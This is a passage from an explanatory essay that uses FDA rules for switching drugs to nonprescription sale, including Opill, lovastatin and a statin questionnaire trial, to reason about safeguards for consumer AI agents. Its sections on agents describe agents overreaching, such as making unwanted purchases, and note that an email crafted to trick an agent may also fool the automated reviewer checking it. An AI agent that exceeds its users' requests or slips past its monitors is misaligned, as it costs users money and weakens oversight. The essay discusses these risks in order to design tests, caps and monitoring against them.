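The rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025, but the Trump administration's freeze on new regulations delayed it until 27 May. In late July 2026 the FDA was still telling consumers that it had approved no drug with an ACNU, and it does not appear to have approved one since. A consultant quoted by Hayes expected AstraZeneca to be the first to apply, for its statin Crestor (rosuvastatin).

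Ordinary switches have also been rare. The FDA asked the public in December 2025 how to increase access to nonprescription drugs, and the FDA Law Blog (2025) suggested that the low number of switches may have been one reason. Scientific American's *What if most medications were sold over the counter?* quotes Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, saying that "everything should be over the counter", except drugs that are unsafe or addictive or need clinical monitoring. Manufacturers liked the idea of more switches but asked for less red tape, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* (2026).

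PhRMA, which represents drug makers, also disagrees with the FDA about who should be able to start a switch. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on Rx-to-non-Rx switches* reports that the agency has sought comments on a route for companies that do not hold the original approval. In comments reported by RAPS, PhRMA argued that the original company knows most about its product and should decide whether to request a switch.

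The FDA held a public meeting on this in April 2026, and its commissioner, Makary, resigned in May. Halpern (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner as Diamantas Exits* that the agency is now getting its second acting commissioner since then, and that pharmacists have been watching for a slowdown in nonprescription rulemaking.

Pharmacists are also watching what happens to behind-the-counter sale, in which a buyer needs no prescription but has to go through a pharmacist. Britain has a legal class for such drugs, called Pharmacy (P) medicines. *Self-administered injections should be considered for reclassification, says OTC body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the head of the British manufacturers' association wants the class opened to injections that people give themselves. In the United States, the pharmacists' association NCPA (2026) told the FDA that any new nonprescription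 class should ideally be available only from state-licensed pharmacies. The FDA had already rejected that restriction for drugs with an ACNU, saying it would reduce access when a pharmacist wasn't needed for safe use. Pharmacists have a commercial interest in the restriction, but they can also notice that a customer seems unsure and ask another question, which a website can't do.

### The statin questionnaire

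Merck's lovastatin failed partly because buyers had to compare their own cholesterol numbers with the label and count their risk factors. In TACTiC, a six-month trial of another statin, rosuvastatin 5 mg, a web application did this for participants. They entered their personal details, cholesterol values, blood pressure and current medicines. The application returned "do not use", "ask a doctor" or "OK to use", and clinicians who did not know the result assessed the same people.

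| Result among 1,196 participants | Figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Application and clinician agreed at first selection | 90.7% | 88.9–92.3% |
| They agreed on the final use outcome | 98.1% | 97.1–98.8% |
| Average change in LDL cholesterol | −35.5% | −36.6 to −34.3% |

The first row is the one to compare with an FDA target. Its lower end would exceed the 85% target typical for studies of the general public but narrowly miss the 90% target typical for people who should not use the drug. The application and the clinician initially gave different answers for about 111 people, and about 23 still had a mismatch in the final outcome. Twenty-seven participants had serious adverse events, none related to the drug.

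The fall in cholesterol is stronger evidence than anything in Opill's diaries, because it would be hard to explain unless most people had taken the tablets.

The trial's weak point is that only 4.1% of participants, about 49 people, had limited literacy, when the FDA asks for roughly a third. In a group that small, one disagreement would pull the lower end of the confidence interval below 90%. These are also the people most likely to struggle with a form that requires an LDL value.

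An earlier study, from 2021, shows how much an agreement rate depends on who takes part. Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* reports that a web application's results for 500 participants matched an independent clinical assessment more than 95% of the time. But 458 of the 500 were people whom the application correctly found ineligible, so refusing everybody would have matched the assessment at least 91.6% of the time. Only the remaining 42 participants, at most, could show whether the application accepts the right buyers. TACTiC, which followed people through months of treatment, provides much more evidence on that question.

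Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic led the research team for the 2021 study. AstraZeneca sponsored the study, had staff on the team, and was also involved in TACTiC. If the company applies for a switch, good agreement with clinicians will meet only half of the requirement. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* points out that the company would first have to show that a conventional label does not work. The lovastatin results suggest that such a label wouldn't work, though they come from a different drug and a label from 2007.

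### When the answers are false

Buyers who rely on a label have to know the facts about themselves and apply the rules to those facts. If they fill in a questionnaire instead, they only report the facts, and software applies the rules. The FDA bases its legal argument for the ACNU on this difference. It accepts that some drugs need a proper risk assessment, but argues that a doctor no longer has to carry out every such assessment in person.

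The facts can still be wrong. Someone may copy a cholesterol result from three years ago or have an undiagnosed condition. Others will lie. Someone who wants to replace their cholesterol drug with a cheaper one, as many people in Merck's lovastatin study did, has a reason to leave the current drug off the form.

Even software that works perfectly will approve the wrong people if their answers are false. Stopping 90% of unsuitable users requires at least 90% of them to give answers that reveal the problem. Comparing the software's decisions with a clinician's will not detect the error if the clinician also relies on a number the participant misremembered. Researchers need to compare the answers with independent evidence, such as a new blood test or pharmacy records.

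A buyer who gets "do not use" after entering a blood pressure reading may also go back and enter a lower one. The company could limit attempts, but some people will have mistyped, so it might be better to accept the correction and ask for a photograph of the reading. A trial should let people retry at home, with no interviewer in the room, or it will miss this behaviour.

As the rule is worded, a lie may not count as a reportable failure. The definition covers faults in how the company carries out the check, and the check may run exactly as approved when someone lies. A company that kept only the records it had to report might never learn how often people lied.

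Patients lie to doctors too, of course. But a doctor can take the blood pressure again.

### Software that renews prescriptions

Utah has gone further by letting software do part of the prescriber's job. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. These drugs still require a prescription, so the software acts as the gatekeeper, whereas an ACNU removes the need for a gatekeeper.

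Renewal is probably the easiest part of a prescriber's work to hand over, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining work is mostly monitoring the patient and deciding whether they should stop taking the drug. The pilot excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software renews prescriptions without a doctor checking each one.

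That is a sensible way to start, but 250 cases can't rule out a rare error. Even if the doctors found no errors, the 95% confidence interval would still allow an error rate as high as about 1.5%. A single agreement rate would not help much in judging the pilot, because most renewals are routine and a system that approved every request might score well. The state would do better to publish how many unsafe requests the software received and how many it refused.

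### Conditions a developer could attach to an agent

The FDA's approach carries over quite well to AI agents. A developer works out which of the gatekeeper's tasks users perform badly and adds a condition to the release that handles those tasks for them.

| Condition | Gatekeeper's job it takes over | How it fails | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying questionnaire | Screening out people at risk | False or outdated answers | Most unsuitable people fail it, judged by facts they did not supply |
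| Supervised trial period | Monitoring early use | The first tasks are easy, or nobody really checks them | Serious errors stay rare after supervision ends |
| Spending and deletion limits | Setting the dose | Many small losses, or harm that costs no money | Smaller losses than without the limit, with most tasks still completed |
| Undo | Stopping before the harm is lasting | The user notices too late, or the action has already reached other people | Users find and reverse staged mistakes in time |
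| Identity check | Screening by age or authorisation | Borrowed or resold accounts | Few barred people get in, and few others are shut out |
| Automated review of actions | Monitoring each action | It misses bad actions or blocks good ones | It stops staged overreach during ordinary tasks |

A questionnaire suits the rule about confidential email, which software can't easily check. A school nurse would answer questions about where she works, whether her account receives messages about pupils, and whether the school has agreed in writing, instead of deciding for herself whether connecting the account is okay, as a permission screen requires. The software could then give one of three answers, as the statin application does: connect, ask your employer first, or do not connect. It could repeat the questions at fixed intervals, much as the FDA suggests a company might repeat its questionnaire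 every three months.

Even after being refused direct access, the nurse can use the same agent if her school deploys it under an administrator. This is like keeping the prescription version of a drug available, and it makes a strict questionnaire easier to defend.

A supervised trial period needs a supervisor. In Utah, doctors do this job. An individual with a new assistant has nobody comparable, and few people would want the developer's staff reading their email. A developer might instead let the agent send messages by itself after the user has accepted, say, 30 drafts without changes. Users who never read the drafts would pass this test fastest, so the developer would need to include a few deliberate mistakes and pass only the users who catch them. Microsoft's early use of Scout by its own employees is a different kind of trial period. It can reveal faults in the agent, but it is little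 guide to how well members of the public will supervise it.

Identity checks can keep out children or confirm that a person belongs to an approved organisation, but they do not show whether a particular task is wise. They are also difficult to add quickly, as Anthropic found when it could not check the nationality of Fable 5's users. Developers use them mainly to prevent misuse. For an ordinary assistant, anything beyond an age check may be hard to justify, given the burden on people without the right documents.

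A developer could also add a check like a pharmacist's, requiring users to have a short call with a trained member of staff before switching on a high-risk permission, such as access to a savings account. If a million users each needed ten minutes, the calls would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 people working full time for a year. That would be a waste for most permissions, but it looks affordable for the few that could empty someone's savings. The staff member might notice that the user was confused or being told what to say.

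### Limits, undo and automated review

The other conditions apply while the agent is working, so they protect people who would have passed any questionnaire.

Limits are the easiest to understand, but developers often set them in the wrong units. An assistant with a cap of $50 a day can still spend $1,500 in a month, so it needs a monthly cap too. A spending cap also won't stop an insulting email, which costs nothing to send. Letting users set their own limits, as Muse does, is useful, but a limit they can lift instantly is closer to a label than to a condition of access. If the evidence for open release depends on the cap, the developer should make it slow to raise, perhaps with a day's wait. The developer should also enforce it outside the model so that, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, it does not depend on the model's memory.

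Undo is attractive because it lets the agent work quickly and gives users some time to catch mistakes they missed at first. It protects people only when the developer controls what the agent changed, so it can't retrieve a message from someone else's inbox. Holding each outgoing email for ten minutes helps only if the user is looking at the screen, which someone who asked the agent to work overnight won't be. The delay should probably depend on when the user next opens the app, at least for messages that are not urgent.

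Automated review takes over the job that people did worst in the experiments. How much it takes over depends on what the software does when it finds a problem. Anthropic's classifier and Meta's Sentinel can block an action outright. If the software only refers the action to the user, the user is the gatekeeper again, and in Yan's experiment people approved almost half of the overreach referred to them. But software that blocks outright may stop something the user wanted and had good reason to ask for. Users should be able to appeal a block, and appealing should take more effort than pressing "Yes".

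A reviewer can also share the agent's weaknesses. An email written to trick the agent may also trick the software that checks the agent, particularly if both run on similar models. A good result in one area may not carry over to another. Anthropic's classifier did well against dangerous commands in coding work, but that is little evidence that it would recognise a bad holiday booking.

### Is the condition needed at all?

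Every condition makes the product worse for somebody, so the FDA's demand for proof that a condition is necessary is worth copying. Meeting it would also be fairly cheap. To test the questionnaire about confidential email, which has a target of stopping 90% of unsuitable users, the developer would recruit teachers, nurses and legal assistants. It would randomly assign some of them to get only the ordinary warning and the rest to get both the warning and the questionnaire.

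The questionnaire group needs about 240 people if the developer expects 95% of them to fail the check, by the same calculation as for a self-selection study. The warning group can be much smaller. If the warning stopped only 70% of unsuitable people, a group of 40 would usually show that it fell short of 90%. If the warning did well, the developer could drop the questionnaire and spare everyone the extra step.

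The study also needs a few hundred people who could safely connect their accounts, to count how many of them the questionnaire turns away. Researchers would check each person's answers against their actual job and, with the participant's permission, ask the employer whether it had agreed. If they didn't ask the employer, they would count a teacher who falsely ticked "my school has agreed" to get past the screen as a success.

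## Weighing the evidence, deciding, and watching after release

Studies of warnings, choices and home use will rarely all meet their targets, so someone has to decide how much a missed target matters. The FDA's reviewers consider what would happen to the people who made mistakes, and whether the benefit to everyone else justifies that risk. This reasoning led to opposite decisions on two drugs that had both tested badly.

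### Opill's approval and lovastatin's rejection

The FDA told its advisers that Opill had missed seven of the 14 targets in its comprehension study, although the study's protocol required it to meet all 14. In ACCESS, only 27% of people for whom the pill was unsuitable turned it down, and the diaries could not show how regularly women took it. The advisers nevertheless voted 17–0 on 10 May 2023 that the benefits of nonprescription sale exceeded the risks, and the FDA approved Opill that July.

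In December 2007, advisers considered Merck's third attempt to have lovastatin approved for over-the-counter sale. MDedge reports that they voted 11–2 that Merck's study did not show that people could choose correctly whether to take the drug, and 10–2, with one abstention, against over-the-counter sale. Yet lovastatin's label had deterred about 71% of the people for whom the drug was unsuitable, a far higher share than Opill's label did.

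Part of the explanation is that Opill was right for most of the people who chose it, while lovastatin was not. A weak label does limited damage when nearly everyone who picks up the box can safely use the product. The two drugs also differed in other ways:

| | Opill | Lovastatin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an unsuitable user | Usually little, but possibly a worse cancer or a late diagnosis | Weaker treatment than a high-risk patient needs, or a needless drug for a healthy person |
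| Benefit to a suitable user | Much better protection against pregnancy, within days | A lower chance of a heart attack, after years of use |
| What people would use otherwise | Often condoms or nothing | A doctor's prescription for some, nothing for many others |

The most serious risk from Opill was to women with breast cancer, because its hormone might make some tumours grow or return. Murry judged that the risk would affect very few people, since such cancers are uncommon under 40. Most of the women in the breast cancer study who wrongly chose the pill also saw a doctor at least twice a year. But doctors were not a perfect safeguard, since 11 of the 206 women had a prescription for hormonal contraception when they joined.

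The benefit looked large because the alternatives were poor. FDA analysts estimated that 38% to 41% of women would become pregnant within a year if they kept using the methods ACCESS participants had used at enrollment. The agency expected a rate of perhaps 7% or somewhat higher for Opill in ordinary use. Some women might switch from a more reliable method, such as an implant, and face a higher risk than before. Murry also conceded that, on the worst reading of the diaries, Opill might reduce unintended pregnancies only modestly. The uncertainty about daily use did not change the decision because even a modest reduction would be a benefit.

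The advisers who reviewed lovastatin generally agreed that it was safe and effective, but objected that too many high-risk and low-risk people would wrongly choose it. A heart patient who swapped a stronger statin for lovastatin would be worse off, whereas a woman who swapped condoms for Opill would usually be better protected against pregnancy. Pickering voted in favour of over-the-counter sale because so many people who needed a statin weren't taking one.

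### What the Opill vote does and doesn't prove

FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Nonprescription Drugs Advisory Committee* (2023), the transcript of the vote, shows the advisers arguing mostly from the pill's long safety record and the need for better access. Kathryn Curtis, an epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, accepted that younger adolescents and people with lower literacy sometimes scored worse, but thought their risk of harm was low and the potential benefit high. Leslie Walker-Harding, a specialist in adolescent medicine, saw no evidence that people managed the risks better with a professional involved. Suzanne Robotti, the consumer representative, asked whether anyone was comfortable with research that had no comparison group.

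Several advisers had reservations. Sabrina Everhart, the patient representative, worried about adolescents and people with limited literacy, and suggested behind-the-counter sale if the FDA refused full approval. Cynthia Baur, a health literacy specialist, urged the agency to keep demanding better comprehension data. Pamela Shaw, a biostatistician, hoped that any further study could be done without delaying approval.

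Because nobody on the panel voted no, the main objections came from outside it. NCHR (2023), a think tank that takes no money from makers of medical products, pointed out that 1% of ACCESS users had taken Opill alongside another hormonal contraceptive, which it said would mean tens of thousands of people nationally. It also objected that a quarter of users with unexplained bleeding had not discussed it with a professional before or during the trial. Elise Berlan, one of the advisers, found it reassuring that 72% had discussed it.

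Murry wrote afterwards that the advisers had generally relied on clinical experience and their view of the public health benefit, and had not expressed much concern about the flawed studies. A developer should therefore not take the 17–0 vote as proof that the testing worked. Lovastatin's advisers voted separately on whether people could choose correctly, whereas Opill's advisers had a single vote that combined proper use with the balance of benefit and risk, so the Opill result doesn't show what they thought about proper use alone.

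The FDA also addressed some of Opill's failures through changes to the packaging. Too few people had understood that they needed a condom after missing a tablet, so reviewers recommended printing that instruction on the blister pack, where a woman would notice the missed tablet. They also wanted the front of the box to say that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. The company agreed to both changes. An AI developer could likewise move a misunderstood warning to the screen where people make the mistake it is meant to prevent.

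The agency has sometimes approved a drug after its advisers doubted the self-selection evidence. HBW Insight reports that the agency approved Oxytrol, the bladder drug, in 2013 although the panel had voted 6–5 that the company had not shown consumers could choose it safely.

This flexibility is safer with a regulator than with a developer. The FDA earns nothing from selling the drug, and its reviewers counted the company's results again themselves. A developer judging its own agent could find an excuse for every miss. Before the study starts, the developer should write down what it would do about each possible miss. Afterwards, it should publish the misses and let someone outside the company check the count.

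### Should the agent be allowed to buy things?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let its assistant make purchases from a user's account, up to a total of $50 a day. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, which a developer making a real decision would replace with evidence.

| Input | Assumed value | Where better evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases a user requests each year | 50 | Logs from an actual-use trial |
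| Time saved on each, after answering approval requests | 6 minutes | Comparison with people still waiting for access |
| Value of the user's time | $15 an hour | A judgment, which the developer should state openly |
| Chance that a request leads to an overreach purchase | 2% | Supervised use, then trial logs |
| Share of overreach purchases the user blocks | 55% | Staged requests in a trial |
| Average loss when one goes through | $40 | Trial logs |
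| Share of that loss the user recovers | 60% | Records of refunds and cancellations |

The assumed blocking rate falls within the range of 40% to 60% that Yan found for the three permission designs. The calculation for one user over a year is:

Time saved: 50 × 0.1 hours × $15 = $75

Expected loss: 50 × 0.02 × 0.45 × $40 × 0.40 = $7.20

The user gains about $68 a year on balance. The developer can then change one assumption at a time to see which of them matter:

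| Change | Time saved | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 | $7 | +$68 |
| Users block only 14% of overreach, as Anthropic's testers did | $75 | $14 | +$61 |
| Users recover nothing | $75 | $18 | +$57 |
| The average loss rises to $439 | $75 | $79 | −$4 |

Only the size of the loss changes the answer, and the break-even point is an average loss of about $417. A few very large losses could push the average above that, even for an assistant that buys train tickets. If the developer removed the cap, and one in every 50 overreach purchases that got through was a $20,000 fraud while the others still cost $40, the average would be $439.

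A developer that refused to release any version of an agent until users blocked 85% of its overreach would withhold a capped version that leaves the average user better off. But users' poor blocking rate is a strong reason to keep the cap, because without the cap, users would be the main protection against a ruinous purchase.

Withholding the capability also has drawbacks. If a million people would have used the capped version, a six-month delay would deprive them of about $34 million in net benefit on these assumptions. Some might instead connect a bank card to an open-source agent with no cap. *Norgestrel for nonprescription contraception* (Yazdani-Sabouni and Chen, 2023) cites a model in which selling Opill without a prescription prevents between 1,500 and 34,000 unintended pregnancies a year. An executive at Opill's maker co-wrote the model, and it uses the disputed ACCESS data, but it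 estimates some benefit in every scenario.

The calculation leaves out harm to other people and loss of privacy. It also treats every dollar alike, although losing $40 hurts someone short of rent more than someone with savings. The developer should repeat the calculation for groups that may do worse, such as people with limited literacy, since a gain for the average user can hide a loss for them.

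### What no serious events can mean

Trials are poor at finding the rare disasters that would change this decision. In the version without a cap, about 0.9% of users would suffer a $20,000 fraud each year. An eight-week trial with 360 users, the size proposed earlier for the everyday assistant, would expect only half a case:

360 × 0.009 × 8/52 ≈ 0.5

It would have about a 61% chance of seeing none, and the developer might conclude that the cap was unnecessary.

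When a trial records no cases of an event, the rule of three estimates how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n people has the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a trial of 883 people, the number who used Opill in ACCESS, recorded no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/883, or 0.34%. Among 10 million users, that would be about 34,000 people. The rule gives a one-sided limit; the two-sided 95% interval that the FDA uses for consumer studies would extend to about 0.42%.

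ACCESS did record one blood clot in a neck vein, in a person with high blood pressure and hardened arteries. Murry considered its significance uncertain. With one event among 883 people, the one-sided limit rises to about 0.54%, or 54,000 people in 10 million.

The FDA could tolerate this much uncertainty because ACCESS was not its only safety evidence. The original trials had followed 1,950 women for a total of 20,833 months, and the pill had been on sale by prescription for about 30 years since. A new agent has no such history. To rule out a serious event that affects one user in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 users with no such event. It could release the agent to 30,000 people, check what happened to them, and only then open it to everyone. This works only if the developer learns of any serious losses, so it should contact users and not just wait for complaints.

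### Which updates need a new test

A clean record with one version of an agent may be weak evidence about the next. Even with Opill, whose tablet stayed the same, the label went through three versions during testing. ACCESS used one version, the comprehension and breast cancer studies used another, and the company submitted a third. Shaw asked the FDA whether anyone had tested the latest change to the bleeding warning, and an FDA analyst said it had been tested.

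An agent has many more parts that can change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the ones that matter in medical products built on generative AI: the underlying model, the prompts, how the system retrieves information, the guardrails, the logic that coordinates its steps, and the user interface.

The FDA asked for advice on this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the agency has not settled whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Comments closed on 19 October. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

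The paper covers changes by the device company, changes as a model continues to evolve, and updates by an outside supplier of the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a company might only have to keep internal records for some changes, but might need the FDA's permission first for others. A middle option is a predetermined change control plan, which sets out expected changes in advance so that the company can make them without a new application.

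A modified device might also have to repeat its pre-approval tests. The FDA calls this re-benchmarking. The tests would apply to the finished product as people use it, not just the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that tests for agents would check whether the system detects when a tool has failed and whether it stops to involve a person before an irreversible action.

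The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would repeat the tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real use, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours the exchange because a study before launch tests only one version of the product. This is a good reason to monitor products but a weaker reason to accept smaller studies before launch, because the first users would bear the risk of whatever those studies missed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

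Re-benchmarking also tests the software without testing the people who supervise it. Suppose an update cuts overreach from 2% of purchases to 0.5%. The agent has improved, but its users may now see so few bad requests that they stop reading them. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for repeating studies with people:

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model, including one from an outside supplier | Repeat the agent's full test set, then run a small trial with users. Repeat the large trial if overreach increases or takes a new form |
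| A new kind of app or action, or a higher spending cap | Run new self-selection and actual-use studies for that capability |
| Fewer approval requests, or a redesigned request screen | Test whether users still block staged overreach |
| A new group of users, such as teenagers or speakers of another language | Test comprehension, self-selection and use in that group |
| A changed prompt or guardrail | Repeat the automated tests, and study users again if the agent behaves differently |
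| A correction that affects neither behaviour nor screens | Record the change |

An outside supplier may update its model without telling the developer. The FDA paper asks how companies could detect this, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics had earlier proposed repeating a performance test every night. For an agent that spends money, a nightly test would cost little compared with a day of undetected mistakes. The developer would be safer still if it could keep using the old version until the new one passes.

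Small changes can add up. Ten updates might each increase overreach by too little to notice, so the developer should compare every version with the one it tested on people, not just with the previous version.

### Reporting harm after release

American drug companies must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about a serious side effect that is missing from the labelling of an approved drug, whether prescription or nonprescription. Serious effects include death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. Patients and doctors can also report directly to the agency. These reports can reveal a rare danger, but the FDA can't calculate its rate from them because many people never report and the reports don't show how many others took the drug safely.

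The main AI reporting duties cover much less of what could go wrong with a consumer agent:

| Law | What a company must report | Would it cover an unwanted purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, in effect since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or serious harm to property | Not usually, and the duty falls on the model's provider |
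| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Serious incidents with systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring | Not usually, because ordinary shopping is not a listed area |

California gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay, so a developer should check whether they apply yet. Other laws cover some of the gaps. For example, EU data protection law requires companies to report many leaks of personal data within 72 hours. But an agent could make unwanted purchases for 10,000 people without triggering any of the AI duties in the table.

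These laws mostly address catastrophes or uses that legislators listed in advance. Drug reporting starts with harm to a single patient, whatever the drug is for. That is a better model for consumer agents, which are more likely to cause many moderate losses than one disaster.

Without waiting for a law, developers could put a "report a problem" button beside every action in the activity record and publish the results every three months. Because an agent's logs show how many purchases it made, developers could also calculate rates, which the FDA cannot do from its reports alone. Users will not report mistakes they never noticed, so the developer should also ask a random sample of users to review last month's purchases and mark any they did not want.

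### Checking the predictions for Opill

Opill went on sale in 2024, so researchers can compare the FDA's predictions with what buyers do. How closely real use has matched the trial is unconfirmed. Sales figures cannot show this, because they do not record who takes the pill, how regularly they take it, or what they used before.

Researchers could compare the pregnancy rate among Opill buyers with the rate in the ACCESS trial. They could also ask what buyers used before, because the benefit would be smaller if most had switched from another effective method, and test NCHR's warning about people who combine Opill with another hormonal contraceptive. In a follow-up study that Yazdani-Sabouni and Chen describe, 83% of ACCESS participants said they would probably use the pill if it went on sale, but that only measures their intention, and they had already chosen to try it.

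An agent's developer should make the same kind of comparison and publish its forecasts before launch. In the purchasing example, it would forecast that 2% of requests lead to overreach, that users block 55% of it, and that they lose $7.20 a year. The developer can check the number of purchases directly in its logs. It could check the blocking rate by inviting a few hundred users to a continuing study with staged requests. If users block only 30%, the developer will know that its trial participants were more careful than the public, and can adjust its forecasts for the next capability.

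### When to narrow or withdraw access

The developer should decide before launch what would make it restrict the agent. Afterwards it will have customers, revenue and a public promise to protect. For the purchasing example, its conditions might look like this, again with assumed numbers:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A purchase gets past the spending cap | Suspend purchases for everyone until the developer has fixed the fault |
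| Overreach rises after an update | Return to the earlier version |
| Unrecovered losses exceed $15 per user a year, about twice the forecast | Lower the cap and find the cause |
| One group of users loses more than it gains | Add a check or a lower cap that protects that group, then test it with them |
| More than one user in 10,000 suffers a serious loss in a year | End open release and keep the capability behind a gatekeeper |

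The developer also has to define a serious loss in advance, perhaps as more than $1,000 or comparable harm to somebody else. With a million users, a limit of one in 10,000 a year is 100 people. If only one victim in ten reports the loss, the agent will have reached that limit after about ten reports. A developer that waited for 100 reports would have allowed about 1,000 serious losses.

The developer should usually lower caps or return to an earlier version before withdrawing the agent completely, because withdrawal would also take it away from people who benefit from it. But if the losses are severe and the developer does not know the cause, it should suspend the capability before investigating.

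A developer can narrow access only if it has built the means to do so. Otherwise it may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of a purchasing agent needs to be able to switch off payments while leaving the calendar running, for one version, country or type of account at a time. It must also deal with orders in progress, since a sudden shutdown could leave someone with a flight and no hotel. Before access reopens, the corrected version should pass the test that would have caught the fault, with participants who have not seen the staged requests.
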